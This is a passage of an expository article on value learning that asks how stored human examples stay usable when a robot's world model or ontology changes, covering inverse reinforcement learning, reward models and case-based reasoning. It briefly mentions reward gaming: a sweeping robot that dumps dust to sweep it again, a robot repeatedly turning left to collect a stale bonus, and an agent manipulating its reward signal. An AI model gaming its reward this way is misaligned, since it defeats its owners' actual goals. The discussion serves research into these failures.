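# Learning human values from stored examples when the agent's world model changes

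## World models, values and stored examples

Value learning is artificial intelligence research that tries to get systems to work out what people want, so that programmers don't have to write it all down. Much of it relies on stored examples of what people did, which of two results they preferred, or how they judged a particular case. The system stores each example in the terms of its current world model, which is its description of the world. If the system goes on learning, that description may change. The old examples are then in terms it no longer uses, but it still has to rely on them to judge situations it has never met.

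### What the robot knows and what it wants

Take a household robot that picks clothes up off the floor and puts each one where its owner wants it. It needs some way of telling what will happen if it acts: a shirt that it drops over an open drawer ends up in the drawer, and a closed drawer stays closed until something opens it. The internal description that yields such predictions is the robot's world model. In the usual notation $s_t$ is the state of things at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and

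$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

means that the present state and the action together fix the odds of each possible next state. The robot never sees the state itself. It gets observations, such as camera images, and has to infer the rest.

Researchers use the term "world model" more loosely than that. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, includes any learned representation that captures something of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. The team traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world in their heads and try out actions on them first.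 It also notes that some researchers want a world model mainly for prediction and others mainly for understanding. Stored examples depend on both, because the robot has to predict where the shirt will land and understand what counts as a shirt.

That second matter belongs to the ontology, meaning the kinds of things and properties that a world model contains. The robot's ontology might include shirts, socks, drawers and closets, plus the property of being light or dark. A different robot could do the same job with an ontology of only coloured surfaces in three-dimensional space. A world model can get better at prediction without changing its ontology, as when the robot learns that the closet door swings shut by itself. Old examples mostly remain usable after that kind of improvement, but they are more likely to become unusable when the ontology changes.

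A representation, which is narrower still, is the form in which the system encodes one input or situation. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) describe a robot that carries a coffee mug and attends to how efficiently it moves, how it tilts the mug, and how near it passes to the user's belongings. Its representation leaves out everything else about the kitchen. They remark that a description could in theory go down to the atoms, but that nobody could observe or use it, and that people also ignore most of what they see when they have a task to do.

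The last piece is the reward function, also called a utility function, which gives each state or outcome a number, higher for better ones. A robot with a world model and a reward function can choose an action by predicting what each one would lead to, scoring the results, and taking the action with the best score. Zhu assumes that someone supplies the reward function, and says in a footnote that designing one is a separate engineering problem. In value learning nobody can supply it, because it exists only as the preferences of a person, who sees the situation in her own way.

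Bobu and colleagues describe a person who observes $o_H$, turns it into a representation $\phi_H(o_H)$, and judges that representation with her own reward function $r_H$. The robot has different sensors and a different representation, so it learns a function $r_\theta$ of $\phi_R(o_R)$. Her behaviour is evidence about $r_H(\phi_H(o_H))$, but the robot treats it as evidence about $r_\theta(\phi_R(o_R))$. If the two representations capture different aspects of the scene, the robot can draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence. Bobu and colleagues cite the old example of a sweeping robot whose representation contains only the amount of dust collected, so the best policy it can find is to dump the dust and sweep it up again.

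### Kinds of example and ways of keeping them

Stored examples come in three main kinds. A demonstration is a record of a person acting, such as the owner hanging a black shirt in the closet while the robot watches. A comparison records which of two results she picked as better. A labelled case pairs a description of a situation with her verdict, which may be a place ("drawer" for white socks), a yes or no, or a score out of ten.

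Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, show how to train a reward function on each kind of feedback. They simulated the human feedback and tested the results in ten environments, mostly walking machines and motorway driving. For a rating, they adjusted the reward function until its total over the rated stretch of behaviour came close to the rating. For a comparison, they adjusted it until the preferred stretch tended to get the higher total. They paired each demonstration with random behaviour and treated the demonstration as preferred, which relies on the demonstrator having acted well. They also tried corrections and two sorts of general description, and trained on all of them with the same two procedures. With error-free feedback, the general descriptions usually did best, though demonstrations did better in a swimming task.

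The kinds of example differ less in their mathematics than in the options the person was choosing between. The owner who hangs up a black shirt has not explicitly judged the shelf.

The robot can store each example as a raw record, such as the video, the sensor log or the owner's exact words. It can also store the example as a list of features, such as *garment: shirt, colour: black*, or as an embedding, which is a vector (a long row of numbers) that an encoder, usually a neural network, produces from the input.

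Bobu and colleagues describe the tradeoffs of each form. Raw observations should contain whatever the person cared about, provided that the sensors recorded it, but a system that learns directly from them needs a lot of varied data and easily learns accidental correlations. A feature list is small and readable, but somebody had to choose the features beforehand and will have missed some. An embedding avoids the hand-picking but also needs diverse data. When the world model changes, a new encoder can reprocess an old video but cannot recover what a feature list left out. An old embedding is worse in one respect, because its numbers make sense only relative to the encoder that produced them.

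In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, Wang and Srivastava (2026) measured something close to this loss. Their simulated robot looks for household objects while one resident falls ill for ten days, recovers, and later falls ill again. Some versions of the robot kept every object sighting, while others kept only notes that a language model wrote and revised each night. When Wang and Srivastava let one notes-only version read the sightings as well, it picked the right room first 84.1% of the time, up from 75.8%.

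For objects that had changed rooms, a simple rule that remembered every room in which an object had turned up lost 59 percentage points of accuracy on the first day of the first illness, but only 31 on the first day of the second. One of the notes-only versions lost 51 points the first time and 48 the second. The notes recorded where things went, often with a time of day, but of the 426 that placed an object in one of its sick-week rooms, none mentioned that anybody was ill. The figures for the second illness come from just three households, and finding a drinking glass is not a value judgement. But a store of verdicts could easily omit context that matters later, because whoever or whatever writes the summary keeps the features that look relevant that day.

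### From a stored example to a verdict

TidyBot, a real robot built for this chore (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, *TidyBot*, 2023), illustrates each step from an owner's examples to a robot's action. The owner types in a few placements, such as yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer, and dark purple shirts and black shirts in the closet. A language model (a now-superseded variant of GPT-3) condenses them into a rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes in the closet. The system passes the rule's two categories to CLIP, a neural network that matches pictures to phrases. The robot drives up to an object on the floor and takes a close-up, CLIP picks the category that fits best, and the rule determines where the object goes. Navy socks, which the owner never mentioned, therefore go in the closet. On a written benchmark of 96 scenarios, the method chose the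 correct place for 91.2% of objects outside the examples. In physical tests, the robot put away 85.0% of objects correctly.

Broken into steps, with the world model's part in each, the path looks like this:

1. **Recording.** The owner acts or judges, and the robot makes a record. Unless it keeps the raw data, the record can hold only what its world model has a place for.
2. **Attaching the verdict.** "Closet" belongs to the black shirt, so the robot has to find a black shirt in its description of the scene.
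3. **Generalising.** The robot may fit a rule or a reward function in advance, as TidyBot does with its one-sentence summary, or it may keep the cases and wait until it needs one. The ontology limits what it can come up with. Without colours there is no rule about light and dark.
4. **Encoding the new situation.** There is something on the floor, and the robot describes it in its current terms.
5. **Matching.** A similarity measure, which is a rule that gives a number for how alike two cases are, picks out the examples that bear on the new one. A fitted reward function has no separate matching step, but it does similar work inside, because situations with nearly the same encoding tend to get nearly the same score.
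6. **Acting.** The robot predicts where each available action leads and takes the one that best fits the verdict.

The matching step deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because the weight given to each feature can change the result even when the owner's examples stay the same. Poole and Mackworth, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describe a simple measure that adds up the weighted differences between two cases, feature by feature. With a heavy weight on colour, the navy socks' nearest neighbour is the black shirt, so they go in the closet, but with a heavy weight on the type of garment, it is the white socks, so they go in the drawer.

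When the robot's world model changes between storing an example and using it, the robot relies on two descriptions of the world. It recorded the shirt and attached the verdict using the old description, but it uses the new one to encode the new situation, compare it with the stored example and make its prediction.

### Meaning and matching

Suppose the robot gets a better world model that distinguishes worn clothes from clean ones. Its memory holds the entry "black shirt: closet", which may or may not cover a black shirt that somebody has worn for three days. The owner may have meant only clean shirts and never said so, since the robot could not have told the difference. The robot now has to find the thing in the new world model that the old label referred to, a step known as rebinding. The stored entry fits at least two candidates (all black shirts, or only the clean ones).

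Suppose instead that rebinding went perfectly and every label points where the owner would want. The new world model came with a new encoder, though, which places garments of similar fabric near one another. The old encoder placed the navy cotton socks near the black shirt. The new one places them near the white cotton socks, so the robot puts them in the drawer. The examples still mean what they did before, but the robot no longer matches them to the right new cases.

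Either failure can happen without the other, and fixing one may not fix the other. Translating the labels carefully doesn't change the distances, and an agent with an excellent similarity measure will still put worn shirts in the closet if their labels are wrong.

Both differ from the owner changing her mind, and from the household changing around the robot as it did in Wang and Srivastava's simulations. The wishes or the facts can change while the robot's ontology stays the same. A new world model is not necessarily a problem. It can bring the robot's view of the floor closer to its owner's, as when the robot learns to tell worn clothes from clean ones.

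### Where the question came from

The matching half is older and belongs to the field of case-based reasoning. In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) describe the field's method as solving a new problem by remembering a similar one and reusing what was learned from it. They trace the field to Roger Schank's 1982 work on memory and reminding, and suggest that the first case-based reasoning system may have been CYRUS, which Janet Kolodner built at Yale and described in 1983. CYRUS answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. Edwina Rissland's group in Massachusetts applied the approach to law, using past cases to build arguments for both parties.

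Part of the motivation was philosophical. Wittgenstein had observed that no set of necessary and sufficient features defines an everyday concept such as *chair*, and one answer is to treat the concept as the set of its instances. This is useful for value learning because most people can point to a tidy room, though few can define one. Aamodt and Plaza illustrate the method with a physician whose patient reminds him of an earlier one, and they note that the similarity should lie in the symptoms rather than, say, the hair colour. Much of the difficulty of choosing a similarity measure is in separating relevant features from irrelevant ones in this way.

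The question about meaning came from people worried about very capable machines. Peter de Blanc wrote for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) uses "model" and "ontology" interchangeably and supposes that programmers define an agent's utility function over the states in its ontology. If a new ontology replaces the old one, the function may have nothing to apply to. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, and in a quantum model atoms are no longer clearly defined objects. He calls this problem an ontological crisis and offers a method, which he describes as ad hoc, for mapping the new model's states onto the old model's states.

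De Blanc considered avoiding this problem by defining the goal over the agent's raw inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent believes about physics. He rejected the idea because builders care about what happens in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent might learn to manipulate the signal.

Soares (2015) brought stored examples into the discussion in *The Value Learning Problem*, a MIRI technical report. It describes a system that builds a causal world model, rates possible outcomes, and revises the ratings as labelled data comes in. Soares argued that a good classifier of outcomes would not be enough. The system must also identify what the labels refer to in its current world model, and must still be able to do so after the model changes, as when a system that has learned to make diamond replaces atomic physics with nuclear physics. He credited de Blanc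 with introducing the problem. He suggested that a system able to infer a better world model from its sense data might also reinterpret the training data and rebind the labels, though he thought the idea needed new insights before anyone could formalise it. Neither Soares nor de Blanc cites the case-based literature or discusses how to measure similarity.

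## Inferring a reward function from demonstrations

A demonstration takes more interpreting than the other kinds of stored example because the person never gives a verdict. If the owner carries her laundry the long way round the living room, the robot records the route and must work out what she wanted. The standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known early success in which a system learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight. Researchers then used the learned reward function to train a real remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

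### From a route to a reward

The robot's world model gives the states (here, the places where the owner might be standing), the actions she can take in each, and the probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The model doesn't include her reward function $R$, so the robot takes several candidates and works out how she would behave with each one.

For each candidate it computes $Q_R(s,a)$, the total reward she could expect if she took action $a$ now and acted well from then on:

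$$Q_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_R(s')$$

Here $V_R(s')$ is the reward she can expect from state $s'$ onwards. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The next step is an assumption about people, which is that they choose better actions more often, though not always:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_R(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_R(s,a'))}$$

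The exponential turns every score into a positive number, and dividing by the sum over all available actions $a'$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$ sets how closely her choices follow the scores. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and when $\beta$ is large she takes the highest-scoring action nearly every time.

Finally the robot applies Bayes' rule. If $D$ is the demonstration and $P(R)$ is how plausible a candidate seemed beforehand, then

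$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(R) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, R)}{\sum_{R'} P(R') \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, R')}$$

The product multiplies together the probabilities of everything she did, so a candidate gains if it made her actual behaviour likely.

Suppose the long way round costs the owner 3 in time and effort. A shorter way costs 1 but crosses a rug. Treat the choice of route as a single action, set $\beta$ to 1, and give the robot two candidates:

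| Candidate | Score of long route | Score of short route | Probability of long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the rug costs nothing | −3 | −1 | 0.12 |
| Crossing the rug costs 4 | −3 | −5 | 0.88 |

The robot sees her take the long route. If it started with even odds that she avoids the rug, the probability is now 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), or 0.88. If she takes the long route again the next day, it rises to 0.98.

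Those figures depend on $\beta$, which the robot's designers chose. One demonstration would give 0.73 with $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.98 with $\beta = 2$. The same exponential assumption also appears in reward models trained on comparisons and in Inverse Reward Design, which treats a reward function someone wrote as evidence of what they meant.

### The route she did not know about

Suppose the owner didn't know the short route existed. The long route was then the only one she could have chosen, so its probability was 1 whether or not she minds the rug. Her walk is therefore no evidence about the rug, and the odds should stay even. A robot that assumes she knows the house as well as it does will still put the probability that she minds at 0.88 after one trip and 0.98 after two. More demonstrations make the error worse, and after ten trips the robot gives only about a two-in-a-billion chance that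 she doesn't mind.

The error comes in through $p$, because the robot computed her options with its own world model rather than the one she used to plan. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, classify this kind of mistake as choice-set misspecification and cite 2020 work by Freedman and colleagues showing that it can be catastrophic.

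The obvious repair is to treat her world model as a second unknown. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, write the demonstrator's simplified picture of the task as a separate set of dynamics, here $\tilde p$, and infer it together with the reward:

$$P(R, \tilde p \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R, \tilde p)\, P(R, \tilde p)$$

In the rug example, suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether she knew about the short route. After one demonstration, it assigns a probability of only 0.63 to "avoids the rug", and after ten, the probability drops to 0.56. This is because someone who knew about the short route and disliked the rug would still take that route about one time in eight, so an unbroken run of long routes increasingly suggests that she didn't know about the short one. To learn about the rug, the robot needs a different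 kind of evidence. For example, if it saw her take the short route on a day when the rug was at the cleaner's, it could conclude that she knew about that route.

Rane and colleagues also give a bound, which they take from Viano and colleagues (2021), on how much a learner can lose by ignoring the difference between the two sets of dynamics:

$$\text{performance gap} \le \frac{\gamma\, |R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \cdot \max_{s,a} \lVert p(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde p(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1$$

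$|R|_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty at any single step, and the last factor is the biggest disagreement between the two models about what happens next. That disagreement is multiplied by $90\,|R|_{\max}$ when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and by $9{,}900\,|R|_{\max}$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99. This is a worst case, but it suggests that small misunderstandings matter most in tasks where people plan far ahead.

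To see whether the failure occurs in practice, Rane and colleagues built three small mazes. Each contained a pink goal, a yellow goal and some large blue blocks. Some squares in the blocks, called "notches", were a lighter blue, and a traveller could walk through them. The simulated travellers preferred either pink or yellow, and they either understood the notches or believed each block was solid. This gave four scenarios in each maze, or twelve paths in total.

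In the hard scenario, a traveller prefers pink but does not understand notches. She goes to pink in the one maze where she can reach it without using a notch, and settles for yellow in the other two. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that she understood notches, inferred with confidence that she preferred yellow. The joint method correctly inferred that she preferred pink. If she had preferred yellow, she would have gone to yellow in all three mazes, so her one visit to pink makes sense only if something kept her from it in the other two.

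Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked which goal each traveller preferred and whether she had realised that she could walk through notches. In the hard scenario 70% identified the preferred goal, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's answers correlated with those of the joint method at 0.970 and with those of the standard method at 0.757.

The maze result convincingly shows that the failure happens. The comparison with people is weaker. The reported p-values (0.029 and 0.242) match correlations over four data points, presumably one for each scenario. The instructions also gave participants most of the answer by telling them that travellers might overlook the notches and that a goal might therefore seem out of reach. The joint method had to consider only one possible misunderstanding, which the researchers had coded by hand. They acknowledge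 that a real setting has countless features that a person might overlook, and that their simple model would not be enough there.

### Many reward functions for one behaviour

Even if the owner knows every route in the house, and the robot knows that she does, her behaviour doesn't determine her reward function. A reward function that gives zero to everything makes every action optimal, including whatever she did. Ng and Russell noticed this problem in 2000, as Arora and Doshi recount.

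The exponential assumption disposes of that particular case, because a person with nothing to gain would pick routes at random. It leaves plenty of others. One family comes from potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

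When the owner leaves a room, she loses whatever extra reward she gained by entering it. Over the whole future, these changes sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where she started. The total reward for each of her options shifts by the same amount, so her behavior stays the same. A reward function that rewards her for entering the hallway and penalizes her for leaving it therefore explains her walk as well as one that does neither.

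Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full extent of the ambiguity for people who follow the exponential rule. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability with which the person takes action $a$ in state $s$, and suppose that the robot knows it perfectly. For any function $v$ over states whatsoever, the reward function

$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

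reproduces her behaviour exactly. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With 100 states and 5 actions there are 500 rewards to find. Her behaviour supplies only four independent numbers for each state, since the five probabilities must add up to 1. That leaves 100 numbers free, one for each state.

All this assumes that the robot knows how well she pursues her aims. In the rug example, setting $\beta$ to −1 describes someone who reliably does the opposite of what she wants. The same long walk then gives a probability of 0.88 that she doesn't mind the rug. Nobody would choose that setting, but the record of her walk contains no reason to reject it.

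Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalised this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which includes the person's biases and turns the reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. More observation doesn't help, because they already assume the robot knows what the person would do in every state. They note that watching her in further environments need not help either.

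Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a robot that prefers the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour will favour the wrong answers. The simplest explanations include one in which she wants nothing and just acts that way, and one in which her only desire is to do whatever she is doing at each moment. A realistic account, with actual goals and actual human biases, takes longer to write down. Any such account also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which she has the opposite goals and a planner that treats each goal as its opposite. The length of a description depends on the language used, so they call parts of the argument only semi-formal, but it is hard to think of a reasonable language that would make the realistic account the simplest.

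They conclude that the robot needs normative assumptions about what people want or how they fall short, and that it can't get all of these from behaviour. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Every working system already makes such an assumption when somebody fixes $\beta$ at a positive number, so the conclusion is less damaging than it may sound. The practical question is how wrong the assumption can be before the inferred reward function is badly wrong too. For example, Skalse and Abate point out that most methods assume people discount the future at a steady rate, while behavioural research suggests that they don't. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which a wrong model of the person led to large errors in the reward function and a less wrong model led to smaller ones.

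### When the world works differently

The ambiguity matters when the dynamics change. It would hardly matter if the robot only had to predict the owner in her present house, since every remaining candidate reward function makes the same predictions there. Arora and Doshi repeat Stuart Russell's 1998 argument that a reward function should carry over to a changed environment better than a copy of a person's behaviour. The copy goes out of date as soon as actions have different effects, even though the person's goals haven't changed.

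That is true of her actual reward function, but it may not be true of the one the robot recovered, because the formula from Cao and colleagues contains $p$. Suppose the recovered function gives 5 points for turning left at the end of the hall, which leads into the kitchen, and takes away 5 for leaving the kitchen. Ignoring discounting, a trip through the kitchen earns zero points overall, and the robot behaves sensibly. If somebody then locks the kitchen door, turning left leads nowhere but still earns 5 points, so the robot has good reason to stand in the hall turning left repeatedly. It would have no such reason if the function gave the 5 points for arriving in the kitchen. Potential shaping is safe in any environment if the bonus depends on where the agent actually ends up, but it can fail when the environment changes if the robot has stored the bonus as a property of the action, calculated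 under the old dynamics.

One remedy is to watch people with the same reward function in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough if their dynamics or discount factors differ sufficiently. They differ sufficiently when adding a constant is the only change to the reward function that counts as harmless shaping in both. The demonstrations then determine the reward function up to an added constant, which does not affect choices.

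Their theorem assumes that the robot knows exactly how both people behave. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how important this assumption is, using an example with two states, only one of which carries a reward. In one environment the agent's actions have no effect on where it goes, and in another a single action has a very slight effect. This pair of environments formally passes the test. But the negative of the true reward function explains the behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second, so nobody could rule it out with a realistic amount of data. In a third environment, where actions make a difference, an agent that follows the negated function tends to leave the rewarded state whenever it gets there.

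Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with an angle $\theta$ that measures how differently two sets of dynamics constrain the reward function. Their upper bound on the error in a new environment is proportional to $1/\sin^2(\theta/2)$, so with everything else equal, it is about 66 times as large at 10 degrees as at 90 degrees. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent off course, with one expert facing a north wind and the other an east wind. The recovered reward function transferred better to a south wind when the training winds were stronger, because stronger winds made the two environments more different. With demonstrations from only one environment, they could guarantee transfer only to dynamics close to the original.

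The newest work, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), lets the learner choose the environments for demonstrations. The system first cycles through the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward function, then requests demonstrations where they would reduce its uncertainty most. In one experiment, with 100 mazes to choose from, a version that skipped the initial cycling did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling alone did with 100. It often picked unsolvable mazes, where every goal was walled off. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that no reachable square was better than any other.

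Villin and colleagues also trained several methods on 100 demonstrations each and tested them on 1,000 sets of dynamics that none of them had seen. The figures are worst-case losses in hundredths of a unit of value, so lower is better:

| Method | Evenly varied training dynamics | Unevenly varied training dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function learned in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour copied from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
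| Reward function learned by cycling through ten | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward function learned by choosing among ten, no initial cycling | 2.9 | 12.6 |

The top two rows go against Russell's argument. A reward function learned from demonstrations in a single environment did worse in new environments than simply copying the demonstrations. Learning rewards had an advantage only when the demonstrations were varied. When the variety was uneven, that advantage was slight unless the system chose well.

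Even unlimited demonstrations can't remove all of the error. Villin and colleagues split the loss in a new environment into a part that shrinks with more data and a part that doesn't, which comes from aspects of the reward function that matter in the new environment but made no difference in any of the training ones. For example, if the owner has never lived anywhere with stairs, even a thousand recordings of her at home won't show how she feels about them.

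These results cover only part of the robot's problem. The experts in them act on the true dynamics, unlike the owner who didn't know about the short route. The experiments are small, with 49 squares to a maze. More importantly, in all of the theorems the states and actions stay the same, and only the odds of getting from one state to another change. That covers a locked door but not a world model that newly distinguishes worn shirts from clean ones, because a reward function defined on the old states has no entry for "worn shirt".

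### Preferences without their reasons

A single reward function is also hard to inspect. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to learn something more explicit. They begin with a list of named values that matter in the task. For each value the system learns a grounding function $R_i$, which scores how well an action in a given state accords with that value. For each person it learns a set of weights $w_i$, and the person's overall reward function is

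$$R(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, R_i(s,a)$$

Two people may then agree on what damages a carpet but differ in how much they care. The system learns from demonstrations and from comparisons between stretches of behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested it in simulations of firefighting and of route choice on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. They describe the grounding as the hard part in the firefighting case. In the road case, the difficulty is that the values are correlated. If the cheap routes are usually also the quick ones, a driver who takes them could be choosing them for either reason, which is the same ambiguity as before.

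Separating the weights from the grounding looks useful for an agent whose world model will change, since the agent might relearn what counts as damage while keeping the owner's weights. But someone has to supply the list of values at the start, and the list doesn't record why the owner holds them.

That last omission is the target of de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He argues that inverse reinforcement learning recovers people's preferences and misses the structure that produced them. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. A system watching her might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. In fact she wants to avoid the flu and believes that the vaccine will help. He proposes to represent the value of an outcome $o$ as

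$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is what the outcome is worth to her in itself. Each impact term is the difference that $o$ makes, by her own beliefs, to the expected value of some further outcome $x_i$. If catching the flu is worth −10 to her and she thinks that the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%, being vaccinated is worth 2. If she reads that this year's vaccine doesn't work, it is worth nothing, though she dislikes the flu as much as ever.

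The criticism slightly overstates the method's limits. If the system's ontology includes flu, the reward functions that fit Miriam's behaviour include one that penalises flu, and $Q$ would then assign the vaccination its value through $p$. However, the method has no way to prefer that reward function to one that simply rewards injections. The criticism does apply to what is usually stored. "Crossing the rug costs 4" doesn't record that the owner avoids the rug because her shoes are muddy, so a robot that later learns to recognise mud can't connect it to the stored penalty.

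Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, had similarly criticised treating preferences as black boxes, using an example from American law. A landowner traditionally owned everything above his land, to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, this rule would have made every transcontinental flight a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed acceptable because landowners lost little and it made air travel possible. A system that had stored only the rule, without people's reasons for wanting it, could not have reached that judgement.

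De Font-Reaulx is optimistic that reasons make values predictable. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never met the man or seen how he reacts to scorpions. However, he offers no experiment. His formula also uses the person's own beliefs, which may be false. Someone may value smoking only because he thinks it is harmless. A system that recovered both the preference and the mistaken belief would still have to decide which to act on, and de Font-Reaulx leaves that question open.

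## Learning from labelled cases by fitting or by retrieval

Even when the owner states her verdict outright, by saying "closet" or giving a tidied room seven out of ten, the robot has to infer a verdict on a new situation from her verdicts on old ones. It can fit a function to the old verdicts and then discard the cases, or it can work by retrieval, which requires keeping them.

### Fitting a score to comparisons

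Most reward models, the neural networks that developers train on human comparisons, rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each result $x$ has a score $r(x)$, and the probability that a person prefers $x_A$ to $x_B$ is

$$P(x_A \succ x_B) = \frac{e^{r(x_A)}}{e^{r(x_A)} + e^{r(x_B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x_A) - r(x_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

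This is the exponential rule from the rug example with two options and $\beta = 1$. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

To train the model, write $\theta$ for the network's weights, $x^+$ for the result the person preferred and $x^-$ for the one she rejected. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x^+) - r_\theta(x^-)\big)$$

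A pair adds 0.05 to the loss if the model ranks it correctly by a margin of 3, and 3.05 if the model ranks it wrongly by the same margin. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss.

Suppose the owner compares a hung shirt with a folded one on ten evenings and prefers the hung shirt on seven. The loss is lowest when $\sigma$ of the difference in scores is 0.7, so the hung shirt scores 0.85 higher. The robot can now discard the ten comparisons and keep only a measure of how strongly she prefers hanging, which it can apply to shirts she never mentioned.

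Fitting also loses other information. The three exceptions may all have come the night before a trip, when she wanted to pack. If the robot's representation includes upcoming trips, training can give them their own weight. Otherwise the exceptions look like noise, and nobody can recover the pattern from the weights later. The amount of evidence is lost too, because 700 preferences out of 1,000 give the same 0.85 as seven out of ten. Because only differences between scores affect the loss, adding 100 to every score doesn't change it, so the model can rank two rooms but has no natural point at which a room becomes tidy enough.

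### Consulting the cases

With retrieval, the robot works out how its stored cases apply only when a new situation arises. *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning* (Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) surveys the field using a four-step cycle that Aamodt and Plaza set out in 1994. Say the robot finds a damp navy jumper on the floor. It *retrieves* the most similar stored case, a navy shirt that went in the closet. It *reuses* that answer with a small adaptation, folding the jumper on the closet shelf because jumpers stretch on hangers. The owner moves the jumper to the drying rack, so the robot *revises* its answer. Finally, it *retains* a new case, that a damp navy jumper goes on the drying rack.

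The cycle relies on similar problems having similar solutions. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues report that this holds in many applications, but that several researchers doubt whether the most similar case is always the most useful. Some systems therefore check a case after retrieving it. In a 1990 design by Simoudis and Miller, each case includes tests and their results. The system uses the case only if the tests give the same results in the new situation, so a test for dampness would have ruled out the navy shirt.

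If the verdicts are numbers, the robot can combine many cases at once. Let $y_i$ be the verdict on stored case $x_i$, and let $s(x, x_i)$ be the similarity between that case and the new situation $x$. The similarity-weighted average is

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\sum_i s(x,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i s(x,x_i)}$$

If the owner gave 8 to a room with similarity 0.9 to the present one and 3 to a room with similarity 0.1, the present room scores 7.5.

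Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2006), in *Empirical Similarity*, derived this rule from axioms about how a person's predictions should depend on past observations. They noted that the score is the average of all the verdicts if every case is equally similar, and the average over exact matches if only identical cases count. The axioms don't specify the similarity function, and the economists proposed estimating it from data. They also observed that the rule closely resembles kernel regression, a standard statistical method for estimating a curve without assuming its shape.

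Gilboa and his co-authors point out that the weighted average can't follow a trend. Suppose the owner gave 9, 8 and 7 to rooms with one, two and three things on the floor. A straight line fitted to those ratings gives 0 to a room with ten things on the floor. The weighted average gives at least 7, whatever the similarity measure, because an average can't be lower than the lowest number in it. They say that their axioms describe someone who aggregates data without forming theories about it.

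### Choosing by remembered cases

A score for a room doesn't yet tell the robot what to do. In *Case-Based Decision Theory*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) gave a formal account of choosing between actions on the basis of memory. Each case in memory $M$ has three parts: a problem $q$, the act $a$ that the agent took, and the result $r$. When the agent meets a new problem $p$, it gives each available act the value

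$$U(a) = \sum_{(q,a,r)\in M} s(p,q)\,u(r)$$

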